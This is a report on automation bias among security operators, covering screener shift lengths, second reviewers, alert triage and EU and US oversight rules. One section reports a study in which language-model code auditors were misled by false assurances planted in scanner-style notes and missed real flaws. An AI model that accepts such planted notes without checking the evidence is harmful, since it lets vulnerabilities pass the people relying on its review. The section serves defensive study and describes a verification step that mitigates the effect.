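Every remedy that relies on operators to overrule the machine assumes they can still do the task themselves. Manzey and colleagues found that people who had used the most automated aid had more trouble when they returned to manual work. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument, though she expected skill to fade over months or years, far longer than a laboratory session.

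People can also learn an AI's mistakes. In an experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), 100 people worked with a biased AI and 99 worked alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the people who had used it still made significantly more errors than the others on the kind of case the AI had got wrong. Vicente and Matute saw the same pattern in their third experiment, where people who had used the AI without a warning later misjudged 24% of such cases, compared with 6% for people who had never used it.

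Among people who had read the warning, the figure was 15%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected later decisions, because this group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI. But it did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, so the protection is uncertain. For a security team, it matters more that turning the software off doesn't immediately restore independent judgement. An employer who wants to measure unaided skill should test staff before they start using the software.

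A longer study suggests that relying on AI may also weaken people's performance over weeks. AInauten's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes an MIT experiment in which 67 people judged whether headlines and images were genuine. They were 21% more likely to be right with AI help, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new images had dropped by 15.3%. If people who never used the AI also declined, for instance because they grew bored or the later images were harder, the drop would not be evidence of lost skill.

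There is less evidence that regular practice without AI helps than that skill is at risk. In the early flight-simulator work, people monitored better after the researchers returned the task to them, but that work measured attention over minutes rather than skill over months. Routine work may also be poor practice. The Australian passport reviewers did no better than untrained people, perhaps because they rarely learned which of their decisions were wrong.

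Practice sessions should therefore use cases with known answers and give operators feedback on their performance. They could also include more threats than staff meet at work, which seemed to help newly qualified checkpoint officers. One hour of practice a week would take about 3% of the 30 hours that each operator in the invented example spends on alerts, so the team of 100 would do 600 fewer of its 18,000 weekly full checks. A short-staffed team will be tempted to cancel practice first, but it would then lose its only measure of whether its operators can still catch the software's mistakes.

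### Effects and costs compared

| Remedy | Error it is meant to reduce | Size of effect | Time cost | Tested on security staff in these trials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with missed faults | Omission errors | 18% overlooked the first missed fault, against 80%; no effect on commission errors | About an hour, then more checking at work | No, engineering students |
| Warning about AI errors | Commission and omission errors | 3 to 16 percentage points fewer errors; the smallest reduction was not significant | Seconds | No, students and volunteers |
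| Instruction to be cautious | Acceptance of wrong advice | 44% accepted, against 46%; slightly less benefit from correct advice | Seconds | No, students and volunteers |
| Short text on how AI works | Acceptance of wrong advice | 49% accepted, against 56% (not significant); rejection of correct advice rose from 19% to 37% | 3.4 minutes | No, school students |
| Deciding first and other forcing designs | Acceptance of wrong advice | Less over-reliance among 199 people; no reduction among 373 | An extra judgement on every case | No |
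| Explanations | Acceptance of wrong advice | Helped only where they made checking easier than doing the task; no average gain in a meta-analysis | Reading time, unless they shorten the check | No |
| Graded alarms | Real alerts left unread | By calculation only, 85 threats found instead of 34 | Saves time | No |
| Regular practice without AI | Loss of unaided skill | Unknown for long-term skill | About 3% of working time for one hour a week | No |

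## Trials of staffing, supervision and accountability

Besides training and screen design, managers decide what operators are accountable for, whether anyone reviews their decisions, how long they work without a break and how many cases they receive. Researchers have tested most of these choices, but seldom in a working security team.

### What operators have to answer for

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students an imperfect aid in a flight simulation and varied which part of their performance they would have to justify. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Holding students accountable for response times or for tracking a target did not reduce these errors.

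This makes sense if people put their effort into whatever they expect to have to justify. Checking an aid against the gauges improves accuracy, but it slows responses and takes attention away from the target.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that telling professional pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier summary, describes the same pattern among students and commercial pilots. But careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the pattern doesn't show that an employer can produce the feeling. Pilots also already answer to an airline and a regulator, so a researcher's instruction may add little. Police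 officers and airport screeners are probably more like the pilots than the students in this respect.

A simulated combat task gave a more encouraging result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students worked with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Holding students accountable removed the extra errors that came with the less reliable aid. Both aids failed often enough for students to notice, so the experiment is weak evidence about software that is wrong once a month.

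### Why rewarding speed works the other way

Many managers count closed alerts because the software records them automatically. Suppose that, in the invented example, one analyst spends ten minutes on each alert and closes six an hour, while another reads only the titles and closes 60. The faster analyst dismisses a real threat about every two hours, but hardly anyone will find out. The monthly figures will show ten times the output, so a bonus for closures would go to the faster analyst.

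Nobody appears to have given some security staff a closure target at random and counted their wrong decisions. The closest evidence is that accountability for response times did not reduce students' errors, and that people matching faces relied more on the algorithm when they had less time. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a researcher's commentary on their own work in Tech Policy Press, adds that AI assistance designed for immediate efficiency was associated with growing reliance, and that people were worse at noticing even obvious errors when the AI later gave wrong guidance. That research concerned the form of the assistance, not bonuses or targets.

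A manager could instead score analysts on a random sample of closed alerts that a senior colleague investigates again. The team of 100 completes 3,600 proper checks a day, and rechecking 2% of them would take 12 hours, as much time as two operators spend on checks in a day. The sample should also include alerts that analysts closed without a proper check, since most of the missed threats are among them.

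### When a second reviewer helps

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made about as many automation errors as the individuals. Only the "pilot" in each pair could press the response buttons, so a "co-pilot" who noticed a problem had to speak up. Across all conditions, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six chances for each. NASA ran a parallel simulation with professional pilots, but only in pairs, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

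One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes as people working alone.

Training made more difference than adding a second person. Students who learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Students told that they must verify every instruction still followed 3.31, and adding the word "Verify" to the screen had no effect. None of these measures reduced omission errors. A rule to always verify is therefore a weak safeguard.

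A second review adds information only if the second reviewer can catch something the first one missed. The second reviewer should therefore not know the first one's decision, and should judge independently of the AI, whose answer may have misled them both. Suppose police software produces 100 wrong matches, each of two officers accepts 20% of them, and nobody stops a person unless both accept. If the officers' errors are independent, about 4 of the wrong matches lead to a stop, compared with 20 if both officers accept the same ones.

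| How the officers' mistakes are related | Wrong matches that both accept |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4 |
| Partly correlated (correlation of 0.5) | 12 |
| Fully correlated, so both accept the same ones | 20 |

If each officer accepts a share *m* of the errors they review, and *r* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*). With full correlation, this share equals *m*, so the second officer costs as much as the first but catches no errors that the first missed.

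Officers who work separately can still make the same mistakes, because some wrong matches fool almost everyone. Suppose half of the 100 wrong matches are close lookalikes, which each officer accepts 38% of the time, and the rest are easy cases, which each accepts 2% of the time. Each officer still accepts 20% overall, but both accept about seven of the 100, instead of the four expected if their errors were independent. A colleague who checks a phone record instead of the same two photographs should do better, since a lookalike's face has no bearing on where the suspect's phone was.

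If the employer hires no extra staff, the second review also takes time from the first. If one full check lets through 20% of wrong matches, two independent checks of half the length would catch more only if each let through fewer than about 45%. An overstretched team might not manage that.

### How long screeners can work

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. CASRA (2023) calls the basis for this limit unclear and suggests it may come from vigilance research. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*, Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) set out to compare the 30-minute sessions then usual in the United States with two-hour sessions. They also questioned whether X-ray screening is a true vigilance task.

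*Why stop after 20 minutes?*, a laboratory study, found no sign that screeners need to stop after 20 minutes. Screeners inspected simulated cabin baggage for an hour, either continuously or with ten-minute breaks after every 20 minutes of work. Performance did not decline in either group. The breaks made no difference to detection, but they did reduce distress, which is a good reason to keep them.

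Much longer sessions seem to change how people decide. In *Temporal effects in a security inspection task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues (2007) analysed certified screeners who worked for four hours or 1,000 images. The screeners found fewer threats in the fourth hour than in the first, but also raised fewer false alarms. Their sensitivity stayed the same, so they had begun to demand more evidence before reporting a threat. They also gave up searching sooner after the first hour.

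The field evidence is more relevant to understaffing. CASRA describes a trial at an airport checkpoint where screeners inspected images in a remote office. Researchers randomly divided about 50 screeners into two groups, one of which continued as before. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a dissertation, appears to report the same trial, which lasted four months. The results cover 22 screeners who worked for up to an hour at a time and 19 who kept to 20 minutes. At low and average workloads, the longer sessions did not reduce the share of threats that screeners found. At high workloads, screeners sped up as the session went on and missed more threats.

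Longer spells could reduce the number of screeners needed. If every 20 minutes of screening requires ten minutes away from the screen, three people can keep two seats filled. With 40-minute spells and the same ten minutes away, five people can fill four seats, which takes about 17% fewer staff per seat. The saving is smaller where screeners do other useful work between spells, such as searching bags. But a manager who extends spells to cover absences will usually do so when each remaining screener has more bags to inspect, which is when the trial found more misses. A safer rule would allow longer spells only while the queue is short.

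### Planted threats and their cost

Threat image projection inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of real bags. If the screener flags the bag, the system shows that the threat was fictional, and if the screener clears the bag, the system reports the miss. Managers also get a hit rate for each screener.

It takes a while to measure a screener's hit rate precisely. At 15 seconds per image, a screener checks 80 bags in a 20-minute spell. If 1.5% of them contain a fictional threat, the screener sees about 1.2 per spell and needs roughly 83 spells to see 100. Even then, a measured hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so if a supervisor ranks staff on one week's results, the ranking mostly reflects chance. A rising score may also mean that screeners have learned to recognise the pictures in the library. At checkpoints with detection software,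 some fictional threats should appear without a red frame.

Planted threats might also offset the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to offset it in their 2007 baggage experiments. Most failed, but a short burst of images with many threats and full feedback worked. Observers then kept a better decision threshold through a period with few threats and no feedback.

A lower threshold has a price. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* also varied how common threats were, and found that this moved the screeners' threshold. The usual formula for sensitivity described their performance poorly, because the evidence did not vary equally among threats and harmless items. A better measure, called *d*ₐ, gives less weight to the false-alarm rate:

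*d*ₐ = √[2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)] × [z(*H*) − *s* × z(*F*)]

Here *s* is the spread of the evidence among harmless items divided by its spread among threats, and the study's estimate was about 0.6. By this measure, a screener who finds 65% of threats with 2% false alarms is about as able as one who finds 80% with 10% false alarms. A screener who moved from the stricter threshold to the looser one would find 15 more of every 100 threats, but would also send 80 more of every 1,000 harmless bags for a search. The usual formula gives the stricter screener a higher score, so an airport that relied on it could mistake growing reluctance to raise alarms for growing skill.

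Planting enough threats to make them common all day would take a lot of a short-staffed team's time. In the invented example, about one alert in 106 is real. Raising that to one in ten would require 1,016 planted threats a day, and checking them would use 169 of the team's 600 hours. Short bursts of practice take far less time and have at least some experimental support.

### Sending people fewer cases

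A team that cannot hire can try to reduce alerts. Stricter thresholds and graded alarms both help in the invented example. Network teams can also suppress recurring harmless events, such as an administrator's nightly scan of the company's computers. If these made up 40% of the false alerts, suppressing them would save 667 hours of checks a day, more than the whole team has. The suppression rule should be narrow, because it would also hide an intruder who can imitate the scan.

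Selective routing goes further by having the software close the cases it rates as clearly harmless and send people only those it is unsure about. Suppose it closes 6,494 of the daily alerts and leaves the 3,600 that 100 operators have time to check properly. If one in 1,000 of the closed alerts is real, the software misses six or seven threats and leaves about 88 for people to find, compared with the 34 they would find by checking alerts at random. Real threats would also become more common in the operators' queue, at about one alert in 41, which should make operators less inclined to dismiss everything.

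The weakness is that nobody sees the alerts that the software closes confidently but wrongly. If a new kind of attack looked harmless to the software and accounted for half of the real alerts, the software would close about 47 real threats a day. Checking 200 randomly chosen closed alerts each day would take 33 hours of work and turn up one or two of these threats, so the team would notice within the week. Without that check, the threats could go unnoticed for months.

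Some evidence suggests that language models can do this kind of filtering. *Trusting the Tool* cites industrial systems in which a language model judges warnings from software that scans code for security flaws, removing most false warnings while keeping most real ones. It also cites work on coding agents that filtered out most false warnings but risked suppressing real flaws. These results are for code, where the model can read everything it needs, whereas a network alert may depend on facts that only a colleague knows.

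### A second AI as the reviewer

Understaffed teams may want to use a second AI to check the first one's output, but the second AI can show its own form of automation bias. *Trusting the Tool*, published in October 2026, tested this with language models that audited computer code for security flaws. The models read functions from 916 pairs, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one, alongside notes in the style of a scanning tool. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study covers 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations from four companies.

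False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same code. The drop was statistically significant for five of the 11 configurations. False alarms did not significantly reduce any configuration's accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model examined the flagged line and found the check.

The models often could have caught the false assurances. During its audits, one DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers separately asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. Unlike an alarm, an assurance gives the model nothing to look for and suggests that the work is done. Unflagged bags may affect screeners similarly.

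Instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but on new functions accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checked every note, and the auditing model was then given the notes that the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. An Alibaba model's gain, from 78% to 84%, was not statistically significant. The extra step doubles the number of calls to the model, but this probably still costs much less than an analyst's time.

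The researchers wrote the false notes themselves and gave the models single functions in two programming languages, so the size of the effect may differ for other security work. All four companies were Chinese, and the study did not audit code with models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even so, six of the seven models in the confirmatory test showed an effect in the same direction, which is a reason not to assume that models from different companies make independent mistakes. An AI reviewer seems best suited to removing false positives. If it is also meant to catch false negatives, it should examine the original evidence before it receives another tool's negative result.

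### How to test headcount itself

No published trial appears to have randomly varied the number of operators in a security team and counted the AI errors they failed to catch. The crew experiment compared one student with two, but the second student did other work. The airport trial varied how long screeners worked at the screen in each session, and it shows that researchers can randomise working conditions at a checkpoint for months without closing it.

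A security operations centre could run a headcount trial as follows.

1. The manager pairs similar shifts, such as two Tuesday nights, and uses a coin toss to decide which one gets six analysts instead of the usual four. Adding people avoids exposing the organisation to extra risk.
2. A separate team plants 20 cases with wrong AI verdicts in every shift. Half are harmless events that the AI has marked as hostile, and half are simulated attacks that it has marked as harmless. This team stops any real response to the planted cases.
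3. The software logs which records analysts open, for how long, and what they decide.
4. Researchers compare how often analysts accept the wrong verdicts at each staffing level, with separate results for commission and omission errors.

If a team of four analysts accepts 30% of the wrong verdicts and a team of six accepts 20%, a trial would need about 290 planted cases at each staffing level to detect the difference reliably, assuming every case were independent. Cases in the same shift are affected by the same fatigue and workload, so a realistic number is nearly double, or about 58 shifts in all. Measuring the two kinds of error separately would take around 85 shifts, which is less than three months at one shift a day.

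The centre could add a third group of shifts with four analysts and two-thirds of the alerts, sending the rest to another team. Each analyst would then have as many alerts as on a six-person shift, but fewer colleagues to ask for advice. If these shifts caught the same share of errors as the six-person shifts, better filtering could replace some hiring. If the six-person shifts did better, the centre would know that extra colleagues help in ways other than reducing each analyst's workload.

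## What laws and policies require of operators and their employers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has unusually detailed rules on human oversight, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act gives duties to providers, the companies that develop or sell an AI system, and to deployers, the organisations that use it.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Commission's official text, *Article 14*, mainly concerns design. It requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output automatically, which the article calls automation bias. Awareness alone seems to help only a little, since lessons and general warnings had limited and inconsistent effects in trials.

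Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule does not bind police, border, migration and asylum authorities where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Those authorities are probably the main users of such systems, so the exception could cover most real cases. A short-staffed force could easily argue that the rule is disproportionate, because every match takes up two officers. Even where the rule applies, both officers can start from the software's proposed match, and experiments on second reviewers give little reason to expect that a colleague who has seen the same misleading answer will help much.

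The European Commission's *Article 26* covers employers more directly. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It does not define support, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Suppose the employer in the invented example trains its 50 operators, authorises them to override the software and keeps the system's logs for the required six months. It could plausibly claim to comply, even though 8,294 alerts a day would not be properly checked. A regulator could answer that operators without enough time to check alerts lack the necessary support. Amendments passed in 2026 require the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, where it could settle the point.

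Article 26 also limits police searches of stored pictures. Police must obtain authorisation within 48 hours, unless they are using the software to identify a potential suspect for the first time from verifiable facts linked to the offence. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the software's output. These rules might not have prevented Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. The search was a first identification, so it would not have needed authorisation, and the police could have argued that the match was not their only basis because a witness had also picked his photograph. Detroit's settlement is stronger because it requires independent evidence before a line-up.

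### Which operators the Act covers, and when

The Act excludes military and national security uses. Its introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components, so most software that triages network alerts is probably not high-risk.

Aviation security equipment comes under separate EU legislation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the amendments, that legislation will eventually incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These include Article 14 but not Article 26, so employers of baggage screeners may never come under the Act's duties on training and support, though aviation law has its own training rules. Among the security jobs described earlier, Articles 14 and 26 both apply most clearly to facial recognition.

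Neither article applies yet. The amendments did not change their wording but postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, including biometrics and law enforcement. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The EU blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A police force could therefore use an unchanged facial recognition system until then without meeting either article.

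### The weaker duty on AI literacy

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, it has only required them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The EU says the old duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

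In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law firm White & Case tells clients that they now face less risk if an employee lacks the necessary AI literacy, and advises them to keep records of the measures they take. A list of courses may well be enough to show compliance.

It is hard to judge how much will be lost in practice, because short lessons on AI had mixed results in trials. But the new wording removes a reason the old wording gave employers to test what their staff had learned. Training can easily go unrecorded, as British police forces show, although EU law does not bind them.

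### US federal agencies

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight, and suitable training and assessment for the people who operate the AI.

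The memorandum goes further than the amended Article 4 by requiring assessment as well as training, but each agency decides what to assess and how often. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Limited pilot projects are exempt.

The memorandum does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system. It also does not bind local police or school districts, so it would not have covered the Detroit arrests or the Kenwood snack-bag alert. It should matter more at the FBI, where few users of one facial recognition service had completed the recommended training.

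### Weapons and military decision support

The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and training in what the system can and cannot do. These requirements are in the January 2023 version, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, described as current in an April 2026 paper.

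The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) defends this flexibility with the example of carrier pilots, who remain responsible during a catapult launch but must keep their hands off the stick because the computer controls the aircraft more safely. The comparison has limits, since a launch follows a known sequence, whereas an unidentified aircraft may be friendly, hostile or civilian.

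The directive applies to weapon systems. Software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people, appears to fall outside it, so even full compliance might not have changed the decision at Minab.

The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers military AI more broadly, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. Under one clause, states should train the personnel who use AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". It makes sense to train the people who approve its use, because a commander can order a pace that makes checking impossible. But the declaration is not legally binding and describes no training course or test. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons used similar language in a May 2025 draft, under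 which states should detect, correct or mitigate automation bias as far as possible.

### Rules on training but not on staffing

| Rule or proposal | Training | Staffing | Time per decision | Measured operator performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Only for the two people who verify a biometric match | Two people for some biometric matches | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | "Necessary support", undefined | No | No |
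| AI Act, Article 4 as amended | Measures to support AI literacy | No | No | No guaranteed level |
| M-25-21 | Yes | No | No | Assessment, with no set standard |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | No | No | Realistic testing, but no set error rate |
| Political Declaration | Yes, on automation bias | No | No | No |
| ARI's proposal | Called necessary, but not part of the proposed law | No | At least five seconds before some lethal engagements | No, it certifies systems |

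These rules focus on what operators know. Experiments give at least as much reason to worry about their time and other duties. But a law setting a fixed number of alerts per person would be premature, because nobody has measured how errors rise with workload in real security teams, and the work varies widely, from a ten-second face comparison to a two-hour network investigation.

Lawmakers can regulate working conditions without setting one number for every job. European rules, for example, limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes. Aviation regulators approve a minimum flight crew for each type of airliner, taking workload into account.

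### Green's objection to oversight mandates

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and made the best-known case against rules of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022).

1. The policies rely on people to notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
2. Research shows that people are generally unable to do this reliably.
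3. The required oversight therefore gives the public little protection.
4. Its presence still makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable, and it moves blame from the agency and the vendor to the operator.

Green wanted an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, then submit both to democratic review. He did not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone.

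Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, gives an older example of the same problem in an opinion article for Military Times. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, often stopped with obscure error messages, and operators had to press a key to continue, dozens or hundreds of times a day. When real faults occurred, they pressed the key again, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. The manufacturer had treated the operator's confirmation as a guarantee of safety.

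Green's second step is too strong if it means that oversight never works. London officers learned to overrule facial recognition software, and Baltimore County's reviewers correctly cancelled the Kenwood alert. Oversight is better described as unreliable than useless, but an unreliable check can still be far too weak to justify an arrest or a missile strike.

The fourth step is plausible but harder to prove. Porcha Woodruff's arrest under Detroit's three-signature rule shows how a procedure can make a bad match look credible, but not that Detroit would have stopped using the software without the rule. A proper test would compare what agencies buy with and without an oversight mandate.

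### Testing and certification as a reply

Kahn accepts part of Green's case, writing that putting a person in front of a machine creates "a false sense of security". She answers that armed forces can control the conditions of use through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. They do have more control over their users than a software company has over its customers. But the Patriot crews of 2003 also had testing, doctrine and training, and some of it taught them to trust the system too much.

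ARI wants Congress to require suppliers to show, before the Pentagon awards a contract, that their AI meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A model card would list the system's training data, known failures and the conditions in which it should not be used.

A card could have warned users in advance that Maven's image recognition had learned mainly from pictures taken in the Middle East and Afghanistan. It proved of little use in Ukraine until its developers added local images. The card might also have corrected the belief among some Centcom staff that Maven would flag stale intelligence, if they had read it. Certification before purchase would leave time to change a bad interface, whereas Patriot's interface was tested after the Army had paid for it.

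ARI's second proposal, a five-second minimum for human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, is much less convincing. The evidence for the figure includes a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and the paper itself argues that operators cannot process a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less. The 20-second approvals that an Israeli officer described would be four times the required minimum. ARI also exempts time-critical defensive systems, which may well include Patriot, the source of its main examples. Commanders could also obtain waivers, though they would have to notify Congress, which would at least leave a record.

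ARI concedes that, besides time, operators need training, a good interface and commanders who expect them to question the machine. The second Patriot shootdown illustrates this. The Army had by then begun keeping launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step, but the officer who took that step did not know, or had forgotten, what it would do.

Certifying the software does not show that its operators will catch its mistakes. A regulator could require a test of the operators and software together, before deployment and at intervals afterwards, with planted false positives and false negatives. For police officers who check matches, 100 planted wrong matches would be enough to reveal very weak checking. The regulator would also need to limit how many correct matches the officers can reject, because otherwise they could pass by rejecting every match.

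Such a test would meet Green's demand for evidence, and it could address staffing without setting a fixed ratio of operators to alerts. The team would take it with its normal number of people, alerts and other duties, and the certificate would be valid only under those conditions. If a team of six analysts passed, their employer could not run the same shift with four until a team of four had also passed.
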